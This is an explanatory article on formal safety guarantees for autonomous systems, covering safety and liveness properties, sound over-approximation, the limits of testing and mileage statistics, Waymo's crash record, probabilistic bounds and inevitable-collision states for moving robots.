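# Formal safety guarantees for autonomous systems: proving that a bad outcome never occurs

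## What a safety guarantee says

A formal safety guarantee for an autonomous system is a mathematical proof that the system, under stated assumptions, never brings about a specified bad outcome. The system may be a robot, a car, an aircraft, or software that acts without a person approving each step. The bad outcome may be a collision, a stall, or a write to the wrong file. Formal verification, the field that produces such proofs, developed in computer science in the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers wanted to show that a program could not give a wrong answer. Engineers have since applied its methods to machines that move. Unlike a good test record, a guarantee covers every course of events that the assumptions permit, including those nobody has observed, so the proof must account for all of them.

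### A car and a wall

To prove that a car driving toward a wall stops in time, an engineer must first decide how to describe the car at each moment. Suppose the gap to the wall in metres and the speed in metres per second are enough. Together, these two numbers make up the *state*. A model then needs three ingredients, which Mitra (2026) sets out in the lecture course *Principles of Safe Autonomy*: a set of states, a smaller set of states in which the system may start, and a set of *transitions*, which are pairs of states where the system can pass from the first to the second in a single step.

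Mitra's running example is an automatic emergency brake. A simplified version might run in one-second steps. The car holds its speed while the gap exceeds 50 metres. Once the gap is 50 metres or less, the car brakes and loses between 5 and 8 metres per second of speed in each step until it stops. Either way, the gap then shrinks by the distance the car covers in one second at its new speed. The car starts at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) with any gap above 50 metres.

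Braking ranges from 5 to 8 because grip depends on the road. Grip is a *disturbance*, meaning something the system does not control, as are wind, sensor error and another driver's decisions. Because of the disturbance, one state can have many possible successors. A *behaviour* is one complete sequence of states over time, and many behaviours can begin from the same state. If a car starts 60 metres away and brakes at the weakest rate throughout, the gap shrinks to 40, 25, 15 and then 10 metres, where the car stops. At the strongest rate, the gap shrinks to 40, 28 and then 24 metres. Infinitely many behaviours lie between these two.

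Two sets of states now do all the work. The *unsafe set* holds the states that count as the bad outcome, in this case every state with a gap of zero or less. The *reachable set* holds every state at which some behaviour arrives from some allowed start. The guarantee is that the two sets have no state in common:

Reach ∩ Unsafe = ∅

The car's last step at full speed begins with a gap above 50 metres, so it ends with a gap above 30. The weakest braking then carries the car 15 + 10 + 5 = 30 metres before it stops, and stronger braking stops it in a shorter distance, so the gap stays above zero. This proof covers infinitely many starting gaps and sequences of grip without checking each one.

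If the road is wet, a step of braking may reduce the car's speed by only 4 metres per second. Starting from 60 metres, the gap can then shrink to 40, 24, 12, 4 and finally 0 metres. This behaviour is a *counterexample* because it ends in the unsafe set, and it alone is enough to refute the guarantee. The car's program is the same as before, so the guarantee fails only because the assumption about the road has changed.

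### Never and eventually

The distinction between safety and liveness properties goes back to *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977), which deals with programs that run several processes at once. The steps of these processes can interleave in too many orders to try them all. Lamport divided what has to be proved about such a program into two kinds of property. A *safety* property is a claim that something will not happen, and a *liveness* property is a claim that something must happen.

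Safety and liveness both generalise older ideas. As Lamport recalls in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (2024), Robert Floyd had shown in 1967 how to prove that a program never halts with a wrong answer and that it eventually halts. Few of Lamport's programs were supposed to halt, so he needed broader properties. He took the two names from Petri nets, an earlier way of modelling concurrent processes, where they mean something slightly different.

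The now widely quoted wording came three years later, when Lamport (1980), in *"Sometime" is Sometimes "Not Never"*, described safety as the claim that "something bad never happens" and liveness as the claim that "something good must eventually happen". He also wrote safety as the formula INIT ⊃ □GOOD, which means that if the system starts in a proper initial state (INIT), it is in an acceptable state (GOOD) now and at every later time (□). For the car, GOOD is "the gap is above zero". A liveness requirement for the same car would be that it eventually comes to rest. "Good" and "bad" have no moral meaning here, and even driving at 71 in a 70 zone can count as a bad thing.

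### The exact definition

"Something bad" is imprecise, and Lamport gave the first rigorous definition of safety in 1984. In *Defining Liveness* (1985), Alpern and Schneider rigorously defined liveness and gave a slightly different definition of safety, which has become standard.

They treat a behaviour as an infinite sequence of states; a system that stops simply repeats its last state for ever. A property is a set of behaviours, and a system has the property when all of its behaviours belong to the set. A property P is then a safety property when the following holds for every behaviour σ, where σᵢ stands for the first i states of σ:

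if σ is not in P, then there is some i such that σᵢβ is not in P for any continuation β.

By this test, P is a safety property if every behaviour that breaks it begins with a finite sequence of states that no continuation can turn into a behaviour satisfying P. The bad thing has happened by the end of that sequence, and Alpern and Schneider call it "irremediable". Conversely, any behaviour that begins with such a sequence must break P, because its actual ending is one of the possible continuations.

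"Never touch the wall" is a safety property, because once the car has touched the wall, nothing it does later can undo the violation. "Eventually come to rest" is a liveness property. A car that has circled a car park for a thousand hours has not yet violated it, since the car may still stop. Alpern and Schneider define P as a liveness property if every finite beginning α has a continuation β such that αβ is in P. Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç explain in *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* that an observer can detect any violation of a safety property by watching a finite stretch of behaviour, but can never detect a violation of a liveness property this way.

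"Any continuation" means any sequence of states, including sequences that no car could produce. A car one metre from the wall and moving towards it at 20 metres per second has not yet violated "never touch the wall", because the definition allows a continuation in which the car stops instantly. Such a stop is physically impossible, so the states from which a collision is unavoidable need separate treatment.

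Many natural demands combine safety and liveness. For example, "Keep below walking pace until you reach the parking bay, and do reach it" combines the safety property "never exceed walking pace before reaching the bay" with the liveness property "eventually reach the bay". Alpern and Schneider proved that one can split any property this way, into a safety part and a liveness part whose conjunction is the original property.

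The general proof starts with any property P. Let P̄ contain every behaviour all of whose finite beginnings are also beginnings of behaviours in P. Lamport (2025), in *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, shows that P̄ is the strongest safety property that P implies. Let L contain all behaviours except those that are in P̄ but not in P. A behaviour that is in both P̄ and L must be in P, and every behaviour in P is in both, so P is the conjunction of P̄ and L. To show that L is a liveness property, suppose it is not. Then some finite beginning α has no continuation in L, so every continuation of α is in P̄ but not in P. Since α is the beginning of a behaviour in P̄, the definition of P̄ implies that some behaviour in P also begins with α. That behaviour is in L, which contradicts the assumption.

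The distinction between safety and liveness matters mostly because they call for different proofs. In *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (1986), Alpern and Schneider tied safety to invariance arguments, in which one finds a condition that every step preserves. They tied liveness to well-foundedness arguments, in which one finds a quantity that keeps falling but cannot fall forever. They also thought it naive to hope to prove that a definition of safety or liveness is the right one, since "good things" and "bad things" are not well-defined.

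### Moments, deadlines and parked cars

If a behaviour violates a safety property, there is a shortest initial part of it that already does, and the violation occurs at the last step of that part. Lamport (2019), in *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness*, suggests thinking of safety properties as those whose violation can be located at a particular step. In the wet-road example, that step is the fifth second. A log up to then is enough to prove the violation, whereas no finite log could prove that a car never stops. The mistake that causes a violation can come earlier. The car hits the wall in the fifth second because it held its speed during the first; if it had braked at once, it would have stopped with 20 metres to spare, even on the wet road.

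Deadlines are safety properties too, even though "stops within 3 seconds" sounds like a promise that something good will happen. If the state includes a clock that starts when the brakes come on, the requirement forbids every state in which the clock has reached 3 and the car is still moving. A car that enters such a state has failed, and nothing it does later can undo the failure. On the dry road, the weakest braking takes four seconds to stop the car, so this model satisfies "within 4 seconds" but not "within 3 seconds". More generally, *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (Henzinger, 1992) notes that a response within a set time has many characteristics of safety, while a response "eventually" is a classical case of liveness.

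For machines in the physical world, people usually want a guarantee with a deadline. A liveness guarantee requires only that something eventually happens, with no limit on the wait, but Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi observe in *From liveness to promptness* (2009) that designers tend to read a limit into it anyway. Lamport grants that liveness is useless in theory, since a program that must eventually finish may still take a billion years. He defends it in practice because it is easier to prove than a time limit and rules out programs that never finish, which certainly would not finish soon enough.

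A model may contain behaviours in which the clock advances by ever smaller amounts and never reaches the deadline. Lamport calls these Zeno behaviours. They cannot miss the deadline, so a faulty model with no other behaviours meets every deadline its clock cannot reach, even if it does nothing. The modeller has to check that the clock can always go on to reach any later time.

A system can satisfy many safety properties without being useful. A car that never leaves the garage satisfies "never drives into anything", and Lamport notes that a program which does nothing satisfies most safety properties. He warns that a mistake in the model can exclude exactly the behaviours in which the real system would fail, so that the proof succeeds for the wrong reason. His remedy is to check that the model can also do what it is meant to do. If a tool reports that two processes never use a shared resource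 at the same time, one should check whether either of them can ever use it at all. Doing nothing does not satisfy every safety property, however. A car parked on a motorway could still violate "no other vehicle ever touches this one" because another vehicle could hit it.

### Never, rarely, and safe enough to sell

A safety guarantee in the sense above means that a bad outcome never occurs. In ordinary speech "safe" often means that accidents are rare, which is a different kind of claim and not a weaker version of the guarantee. Lamport counts a program as correct only if every possible execution satisfies the required properties, though he admits he would be happy with a program that did the right thing 99.99% of the time.

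The two claims differ logically because a single behaviour that ends at the wall refutes "never", while no single behaviour can refute "fewer than one collision in a million trips". Whether one crash is too many depends on all the other trips. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, make this point about the response times of computer services. A limit on the average response time over all executions is not a property of individual executions, and a system can satisfy it even if a few rare executions are very slow. They call such requirements hyperproperties, which are conditions on the whole set of behaviours.

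A safety proof and a low accident rate do not imply each other on real roads. If a system can reach a collision, a guarantee that it never collides is false, even if collisions are so rare that its accident rate is excellent. A system with a valid proof for dry roads can also have a poor safety record in a rainy town, because the proof does not cover wet roads.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses "quantitative safety guarantee" for both a proof that a system meets its specification for all inputs, relative to a model of the world, and a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation. It uses "safety" in the broad sense common in AI, for the most important requirements of any kind, and not in Alpern and Schneider's sense. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) distinguishes formal verification, which gives a "100%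 guarantee given specified assumptions", from the larger family of methods for quantifying risk, of which it is a special case. It adds that neither could yet give strong assurance about the behaviour of the most advanced AI systems.

Mathematics does not settle whether a product is safe enough to sell. Dalrymple and colleagues describe how a society might mandate a maximum yearly rate for accidents of a certain size, and they think such criteria should ideally be set through collective deliberation. They note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. People drive over bridges because the failure rate is that low, without a proof that no bridge will fall. Conversely, a regulator might reject a car proven never to touch a wall if it brakes hard for every drifting plastic bag.

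### Sound methods, and what they are sound about

A few sums were enough to find the toy car's reachable set, but for most real systems nobody can compute it exactly. Engineers instead compute an *over-approximation*, a set that contains every reachable state and perhaps some others. Suppose a method tracks the gap and the speed as separate ranges. After the first second of dry-road braking from 40 metres, the gap is between 25 and 28 metres and the speed is between 12 and 15. A gap of 25 metres with a speed of 12 fits both ranges, but the car cannot reach that state, because the gap shrinks to 25 only if the speed is 15. Including the extra state does not invalidate a safety proof, because if the larger set contains no unsafe states, neither does the true reachable set.

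As Mitra stresses, if the larger set touches the unsafe set, the analysis does not show whether the system is safe. Suppose a cruder method saves computation by rounding the smallest possible gap down to a multiple of ten after every step. Starting from 60 metres, it gets 40, then 20 (rounded down from 25), then 10, then 0 (rounded down from 5). It reports a possible collision, although the real car stops with at least 10 metres to spare.

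Both methods are *sound*, which means that they never declare an unsafe model safe, though they may raise false alarms about safe ones. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "cannot tell" is sound. A useful method must also be precise enough to prove many safe systems safe. Test drives, by contrast, can find a genuine counterexample, but they cannot show that none exists, however many of them go well.

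A sound method guarantees only what happens in the model. Lamport gives the example of a planet that astronomers treat as a single point with mass. Engineers sometimes use that model to plan the paths of real spacecraft, but it can't predict the planet's weather. Mitra lists what his model of an emergency brake leaves out: friction, uncertainty in the sensors and in the behaviour of the vehicle ahead, and the timing of the control loop. The toy car model leaves out all of these and more. If ice on a real road means the brakes can slow the car by only 3 metres per second each second, the car will hit the wall even though the dry-road proof is mathematically correct.

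## What tests, driven miles and statistical bounds can show

Suppose nobody had proved that the toy car always stops before the wall, and an engineer tried to show it with test drives instead. The engineer starts the car at distances from 60 to 150 metres from the wall, in steps of 10 metres. Every test uses the most slippery road the model allows, on which braking slows the car by 5 metres per second every second. The car passes all ten tests, stopping at least 10 metres before the wall each time.

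A second car has slightly worn brakes, which slow it by only 4.9 metres per second each second. It passes the same ten tests with at least 9 metres to spare. If it starts 70.5 metres from the wall, however, it is 50.5 metres away after one second, still too far for the brakes to come on. They come on at 30.5 metres, but this car needs 31 metres to stop, so it hits the wall. The same happens from any start up to one metre above 50, 70, 90, 110 or 130 metres, and none of the ten tests starts in these ranges.

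### Why one unexamined state is enough

The worn brakes illustrate a general argument. Suppose a method declares a system safe without examining a reachable state s, and assumes nothing that connects s to the states it did examine. Another system could behave identically in every other state but go from s straight into the unsafe set. The method would run the same checks on that system, get the same results and wrongly declare it safe, so the method is unsound.

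In this argument, examining a state means accounting for every state that could follow it, and a single drive through it shows only one of them. So even a million crash-free runs can't prove that the system will never crash, although one crash would disprove it.

A sound method must therefore be exhaustive, meaning that it covers every case. It need not list them all, because an assumption or an argument can extend a result from some states to others. The engineer implicitly used one such argument. Better grip never makes the car stop later, so a test on the worst road also covers all better roads for the same starting gap.

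Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, survey other assumptions that do this work. One is Lipschitz continuity, which limits how quickly a quantity can change between neighbouring states. Let h be a number that is zero or less wherever the requirement holds. Suppose that h is at most μ in every sampled state, that every state lies within a distance ρ of some sample, and that h changes by at most L per unit of distance. Then the requirement holds everywhere if

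μ + Lρ ≤ 0.

A finite number of samples now gives a guarantee that is not probabilistic, but the number needed grows exponentially with the number of quantities in the state. For example, a grid with 100 values for each of six quantities has a trillion points.

The guarantee also depends on L being correct. Suppose the engineer believes that moving the start by one metre changes the final gap by at most one metre. Every start between 55 and 155 metres lies within 5 metres of a test, and the worn car passed each test with at least 9 metres to spare, so the engineer would conclude that it always stops at least 4 metres short of the wall. In fact it stops 19 metres short from a start of 70 metres and hits the wall from 70.5. The rule that turns the brakes on at 50 metres makes the final gap jump, so no finite L is correct.

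### Dijkstra's multiplier

Dijkstra (1970) made the best-known remark about the limits of testing in *Notes on Structured Programming*, where he concluded that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". One of his examples was a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ pairs of such numbers, and trying them all at some tens of microseconds each would take more than 10,000 years. The machine will perform almost none of these multiplications in its lifetime, but users need it to get all of them right because nobody knows in advance which ones it will perform.

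Dijkstra's remark was about testing a mechanism as a black box, by trying inputs and looking at outputs, though people often quote it as a dismissal of testing. He advised looking inside the mechanism. When he later restated the remark in *On the reliability of programs*, he described how someone who studies the internal structure can argue that if certain cases work, "all others must work as well".

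Addition is a simpler example than multiplication. A circuit that adds two 27-bit numbers also has 2⁵⁴ possible inputs, but one common design is a row of 27 identical stages, each of which adds two digits and a carry from its neighbour. Each stage has only eight possible inputs, so 216 checks cover all the stages and can be done in an afternoon. If every stage passes, the schoolbook argument for carrying digits shows that the circuit adds every pair of numbers correctly. This assumes that a stage's output depends only on its three inputs, which one can learn only by looking inside the circuit.

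The problem is worse for large systems. Dijkstra pointed out that if each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole system is correct with probability of about pᴺ. If a program has a thousand components, each with a 99.9% chance of being correct, the whole program has only a 37% chance of being correct.

### How many miles without a failure

A clean record does support a claim about rates if the tester picks the cases at random. If the engineer draws starting gaps evenly from between 50 and 150 metres, 5% of the worn car's runs will hit the wall. The chance that n runs all miss the dangerous gaps is 0.95ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 59. With brakes that take off 4.99 metres per second instead of 4.9, it takes 598 runs to bring that chance below 5%. As the braking figure approaches 5, at which the car is safe, the number of runs needed grows without limit.

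The same calculation works for miles on real roads. Let r be the probability of a failure in one mile, and suppose that the miles are independent of one another. Then n miles pass without a failure with probability (1 − r)ⁿ, which for small r is very nearly e^(−rn). Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

n = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r.

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its own rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. The formula gives much smaller numbers for more frequent events:

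| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles needed | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 65 days |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 26 days |

The 95% confidence level means that if a fleet's true death rate were 1.09 per 100 million miles or higher, at most one such test in twenty would end without a death. It is not the probability that the fleet's rate is lower than that. If one death occurred during the test, the fleet would need about 435 million miles in total to support the same conclusion. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a death rate of this size to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the hundred cars. No number of miles brings the bound down to zero, since after n miles without a death it is still about 3/n deaths per mile.

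All these figures assume that the failure rate stays constant and that future driving resembles the test driving. Strictly speaking, a software update resets the mileage count to zero, unless there is reason to think the new version fails no more often than the old one.

### A million years of testing

Aviation sets stricter targets than road traffic. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) gives the example of a system allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a 10-hour mission, or about one failure in ten billion hours. At that rate, a single unit would run for an average of 1,141,550 years before failing. With 10,000 units on test, the wait would still be 114 years. By the formula above, demonstrating a target ten times looser, one failure in a billion hours, takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or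 about 342,000 years on one unit.

The two NASA researchers also examined ways engineers hoped to avoid these numbers. One was to use reliability growth models, which extrapolate from a program's repair history. In one experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the flight target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years because it would hardly ever cause a failure.

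Another hope was redundancy. If two separately written programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and do so independently, they fail in the same hour only once in ten billion. Butler and Finelli objected that nobody can justify the independence by experiment, since confirming such a low rate of joint failure would take as long as testing a single program to the same standard. Speeding up the tests helps when inputs are infrequent. If a system receives one input a day and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, testing takes only 1.3 years. A flight controller receives ten or more inputs every second, so speeding up its tests saves hardly any time.

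Butler and Finelli add that software does not wear out. Its answer to a given input is either right or wrong, and it has a failure rate only because its surroundings supply inputs irregularly. The failure rate therefore depends on both the program and its surroundings, and it can change when the same program is used on different roads.

### What Waymo's record supports

Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, about as many as Kalra and Paddock's threshold. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, or 841 fewer crashes in total. The comparison includes crashes regardless of who was at fault. Waymo (2026) had reported the same 82% reduction in March, after 170 million miles, so one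 unusually good quarter does not explain the figure.

An outside analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found fewer crashes, with 1.28 per million miles for Waymo's cars against 4.06 for human drivers over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. The size of the reduction is less certain. The institute found a reduction of 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Waymo's own analysis of injury crashes found its largest reduction, 90%, in San Francisco. The results depend heavily on the human crash rate used for comparison. In Waymo's data, that rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, while the rate for Waymo's cars is nearly the same in both.

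These numbers are strong evidence that the fleet injures fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the streets where it operates. They are weaker evidence about deaths, because Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries, and its figures imply only about three crashes in that group, compared with an expected 58. The comparison with human drivers doesn't cover freeways, because the human benchmark excludes them.

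On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars "entered an active construction closure" on U.S. Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Six days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". The department had also seen other incursions into work zones (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide. It said no collisions or injuries had resulted (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Fortune, 2026).

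The incident would refute any guarantee that these cars never enter an active closure, however well they drove for the other 271 million miles. It did not change their rate of injury crashes, because nobody was hurt.

The formula for miles treats each mile as an independent draw, but cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same place. The three cars in the incident entered the same closure, so their errors were probably not independent. A fleet's miles therefore provide less information about unfamiliar situations than the same number of independent miles would.

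### Should measured rates decide deployment?

There is a good case for allowing a car on the road on statistical evidence of safety, without a formal proof. People want a safe car to reduce deaths and injuries, and a crash rate measures this directly. It includes the effects of dirty sensors, worn tyres and impatient drivers in the next lane, which a mathematical model may leave out. States license human drivers without a proof that they will never crash. Crashes killed 32,719 people on American roads in 2013, according to the figure Kalra and Paddock used, so more people would die if a demonstrably safer car were kept off the road until someone proved it perfect.

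Larger fleets have strengthened the case since 2016. Waymo reported driving 4 million miles a week in March. At that rate, a fleet covers 275 million miles in about 16 months instead of 12.5 years, and in one week it exceeds the distance that the formula requires for injuries.

A company has to put the cars on the road to collect this evidence. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot establish whether the cars are safe before release, and they recommended regulations that change as evidence comes in. California's restriction is one such regulation. It applies to freeways and, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, lasts until Waymo corrects the problems. Waymo calls its crash data "retrospective validation" and uses other methods to assess whether its software is ready.

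Measured rates seem the right standard for ordinary road crashes, which are frequent enough to count and each do limited harm. They are a poor standard for a failure that would be intolerable even once, such as a fault that makes every car in a city accelerate at the same moment, because measuring its rate would require the disaster to happen. Ruling out such a failure beforehand requires some argument about how the system works.

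### Failure probability at most p, with confidence c

Many papers on robots and automatic controllers guarantee that the probability of failure is at most p, with confidence c. The simplest example is the formula for miles driven without a failure. If N independent runs all succeed, the guarantee holds for any p and c with (1 − p)ᴺ ≤ 1 − c. Showing that the failure probability is at most 0.1% with 95% confidence therefore takes at least 2,995 runs, all successful.

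The *scenario approach* extends this to designs that engineers choose using the sample. Suppose an engineer measures how much distance the car needs to stop on N randomly chosen roads, and sets the brakes to come on at the longest of these distances. The car fails on a new road only if it needs more distance to stop there than on any of the N roads. Because the engineer chooses only one number, the required sample size stays the same. After 2,995 roads, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that the car needs more than the chosen distance on at most 0.1% of roads.

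A design with more adjustable numbers can fit the sample closely and still do badly elsewhere, so it needs a larger sample. For convex optimisation problems with v + 1 adjustable numbers, Samari and colleagues give a size that is always sufficient:

N ≥ (2/p) · (ln(1/(1 − c)) + v + 1).

With eleven adjustable numbers and the same p and c, this comes to 27,992 samples. Cutting the chance of an unlucky sample from one in twenty to one in ten billion raises N only to 68,052. But reducing p tenfold multiplies N by ten, and p = 0 would take infinitely many samples. Samari and colleagues warn that the approach cannot rule out rare but critical violations, even in a system with no randomness.

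*Conformal prediction* uses a prediction rule's past errors to set a safety margin. Suppose a car's software predicts stopping distances, and the engineer has recorded how far short each of 99 past predictions fell. The engineer adds the largest shortfall to every new prediction. If the new case is as likely as any of the old ones to be the worst of the hundred, the padded prediction is too short with a probability of at most 1%. This holds under *exchangeability*, which means that every order of the hundred cases is equally probable. The engineer doesn't need to know how the predictor works. The 1% is an average over random draws of both the 99 old cases and the new one, so the basic method gives no separate confidence level c, although some variants do.

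If one day in a hundred is icy, a rule that fails on every icy day and on no other still satisfies the 1% bound, because the bound limits only the average failure rate. Both methods also depend on new cases coming from the same source as the sample, so distances an engineer measured in July provide no guarantee for January.

Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, encountered this problem with robots that steer by camera. Their software forecasts the coming images from recent ones and estimates the probability that, for example, a racing car will stay on the track. Conformal calibration then bounds the error of the estimate. Over long horizons, the forecast images differ increasingly from the safety evaluator's training images, and its probabilities become unreliable. The researchers therefore had the evaluator adapt to the drifting images without safety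 labels. In two simulated tasks and on small physical cars, this kept accuracy high and produced substantially fewer false positives. Even with this useful improvement, ruling out a system that fails only in new conditions still requires an observed outcome from those conditions or an assumption that connects them to the old ones.

### Probabilities that weigh every future

A probability can also be calculated from a model of the system, without sampling. Suppose that in each second of braking the toy car has a one in a hundred chance of meeting a wet patch, independently of the other seconds. Each second of braking slows the car by 4 metres per second on a wet patch and by 5 otherwise. From a start of 60 metres, the car hits the wall only if all four of its first braking seconds are wet, and the probability of that is one in 100 million. From 70.1 metres, where it would stop with 10 centimetres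 to spare on a dry road, one wet second is enough to make it hit the wall, so the probability of a crash is about 4%.

These figures account for every possible sequence of wet and dry seconds, weighted by its probability. To reach the smaller figure by sampling, the engineer would need about 300 million runs without a failure, and even then would have only an upper bound at 95% confidence.

For larger models, a computer obtains such numbers step by step. Let T(s, s′) be the probability of passing from state s to state s′ in one step, and let Pₖ(s) be the probability of reaching the unsafe set from s within k steps. Then Pₖ(s) is 1 if s is unsafe, P₀(s) is 0 for every other state, and otherwise

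Pₖ(s) = Σ T(s, s′) · Pₖ₋₁(s′),

where the sum runs over all the successors s′. Each round of the calculation extends every future by one step without listing the futures separately.

When the exact probability of safety is too hard to compute, it can still be bounded from below and above. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for a neural network whose inputs carry random noise with a known bell-shaped distribution. The program divides the input space into boxes and tries to prove that each box is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The total probability of the safe boxes is a lower bound on the probability of safety, and one minus the total for the unsafe boxes is an upper bound. The program keeps dividing the most probable undecided box until the two bounds are close together. It uses random samples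 to decide where to divide, but an unlucky sample can only slow the program, because the bounds depend on the proofs.

Such a result needs no confidence level, and Dalrymple and colleagues would count it as a quantitative safety guarantee. Its accuracy depends on the probabilities in the model. On real roads, wet patches tend to cluster. If one stop in a hundred is wet throughout and the others are dry, the car that starts at 60 metres hits the wall once in a hundred stops, a million times the rate calculated by treating each second as independent.

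An engineer who does not know the exact probabilities can use ranges instead, as in the *interval Markov decision processes* that Samari and colleagues describe. Suppose the road has a 1% chance of being wet in the first second of braking, and each wet second has between a 1% and a 100% chance of being followed by another. The probability of hitting the wall when braking from 60 metres away is then between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 100. The engineer would have to find out how water lies on real roads to narrow that range.

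## Why being safe now is not enough: states that lead to unavoidable collision

Some states make a crash certain even though nothing bad has happened yet. For example, a car one metre from a wall and moving towards it at 20 metres per second will hit it whatever the car's program does. A safety guarantee therefore has to cover what can follow from a state as well as the state itself.

### A robot on a line

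In *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, Fraichard (2007) worked out what a robot must take into account by studying a very simple one, a point that moves along a straight line with limited speed and acceleration. Suppose it is travelling at v = 20 m/s and can accelerate or brake at no more than a = 5 m/s².

If a stationary object lies ahead, the robot needs v/a = 4 seconds to stop, and in that time it covers

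v² / (2a) = 40 metres.

The toy car needed only 30 metres to stop because its speed fell in one-second jumps. A robot that ignored its own braking distance might move to a point 30 metres from the object at full speed because nothing occupies that point. It would then hit the object whatever it did. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so at 40 metres per second it is 160 metres.

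Now let the object approach at w = 10 metres per second. Stopping no longer helps for long, because the object keeps coming. The robot has to brake, go into reverse and back away as fast as the object advances. Relative to the object, it starts at 30 metres per second and has to lose all of that speed, which takes six seconds and a gap of

(v + w)² / (2a) = 90 metres.

During those six seconds the robot moves forward 40 metres and back 10, while the object covers 60. A robot that treated the object as stationary would leave less than half the necessary gap.

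Finally, suppose the object is 60 metres away when the robot begins to brake as hard as it can. After t seconds the gap is 60 − 30t + 2.5t² metres. At two seconds the gap is 10 metres, so a planner that checks only the next two seconds finds no collision and accepts the plan. The gap reaches zero after about 2.54 seconds, when the robot and object are closing at 17 metres per second. Full braking delays the collision the longest, and accelerating would bring it forward to about 1.75 seconds. The collision comes within the planner's two-second window about half a second into the plan, but it was unavoidable from the start.

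Fraichard drew one requirement from each of the three cases. To decide how to move, a robot should:

1. consider its own dynamics, meaning how quickly it can change its motion;
2. consider the future behaviour of the objects around it;
3. reason over an unlimited time horizon.

### How far ahead is far enough

A horizon of six seconds would have been enough in the last example, because the robot can match the object's speed within that time, but no fixed horizon is long enough for every case. Suppose the robot's top speed in reverse were 9 metres per second. The object would close the gap by at least a metre every second and would eventually hit the robot from any starting distance. If it started a kilometre away from a stationary robot, the collision would come after more than a quarter of an hour.

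A limited horizon is enough in some situations. Fraichard notes that if nothing else moves, the robot only needs to look ahead as far as the time it takes to stop. If it is heading for a place where it will be safe, it only needs to look ahead until it arrives.

A limited horizon can suffice among moving objects too, but its length depends on the situation. In *Will the Driver Seat Ever Be Empty?* (2014), Fraichard imagines a robot inside a trash compactor. Say the plate will reach the robot in 10 seconds, the nearest exit is 4 metres away, and the robot's top speed is 2 metres per second. The robot needs two seconds to get out, so it must start within eight. If it takes one second to decide, it has to look at least three seconds ahead. With an exit 400 metres away, it would have to look more than 200 seconds ahead. The time to decide is also limited, and can be very short when the plate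 is close or fast.

A more general solution is to control how a plan ends. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) describes controllers that plan a few seconds ahead and must finish each plan in a set of states where the robot can remain safely forever, such as standing still beside a wall. If the controller finds no new plan a moment later, the robot completes the old one and stays in the set, so a finite calculation can guarantee safety indefinitely. Pek and Althoff call regions that allow road vehicles to stay safe indefinitely *invariably safe sets*. The argument can fail if the robot discovers a new obstacle between two plans, because the place where the old plan ends may no longer be safe.

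### Who was avoiding whom?

Fraichard also examined methods that robots were already using among the public. Rackham, a museum tour guide in Toulouse, used the *nearness diagram*, which chooses a direction from a map of the free space around the robot. Three other museum and exhibition guides, Rhino, Minerva and Robox, used the *dynamic window*, which allows a velocity only if the robot can stop before hitting anything. The dynamic window accounts for the robot's dynamics, but both methods treat a walking person as a stationary object.

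The automated wheelchair MAid drove through the concourse of Ulm's central station using *velocity obstacles*. This method rules out velocities that would lead to a collision if everyone kept moving at a constant velocity. In practice it ignored collisions beyond a chosen time, so it did not meet the requirement to look ahead indefinitely. Automated forklifts and container carriers braked when something unexpected appeared in front of them but did not allow for its movement, and Fraichard remarks that such vehicles collide with things.

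Yet the tour-guide robots and the wheelchair had operated in crowds for long periods without noticeable collision problems. Fraichard conjectured, "at the risk at being provocative", that this was only because people had been avoiding them. He suggested that there could have been collisions if those people had been blind.

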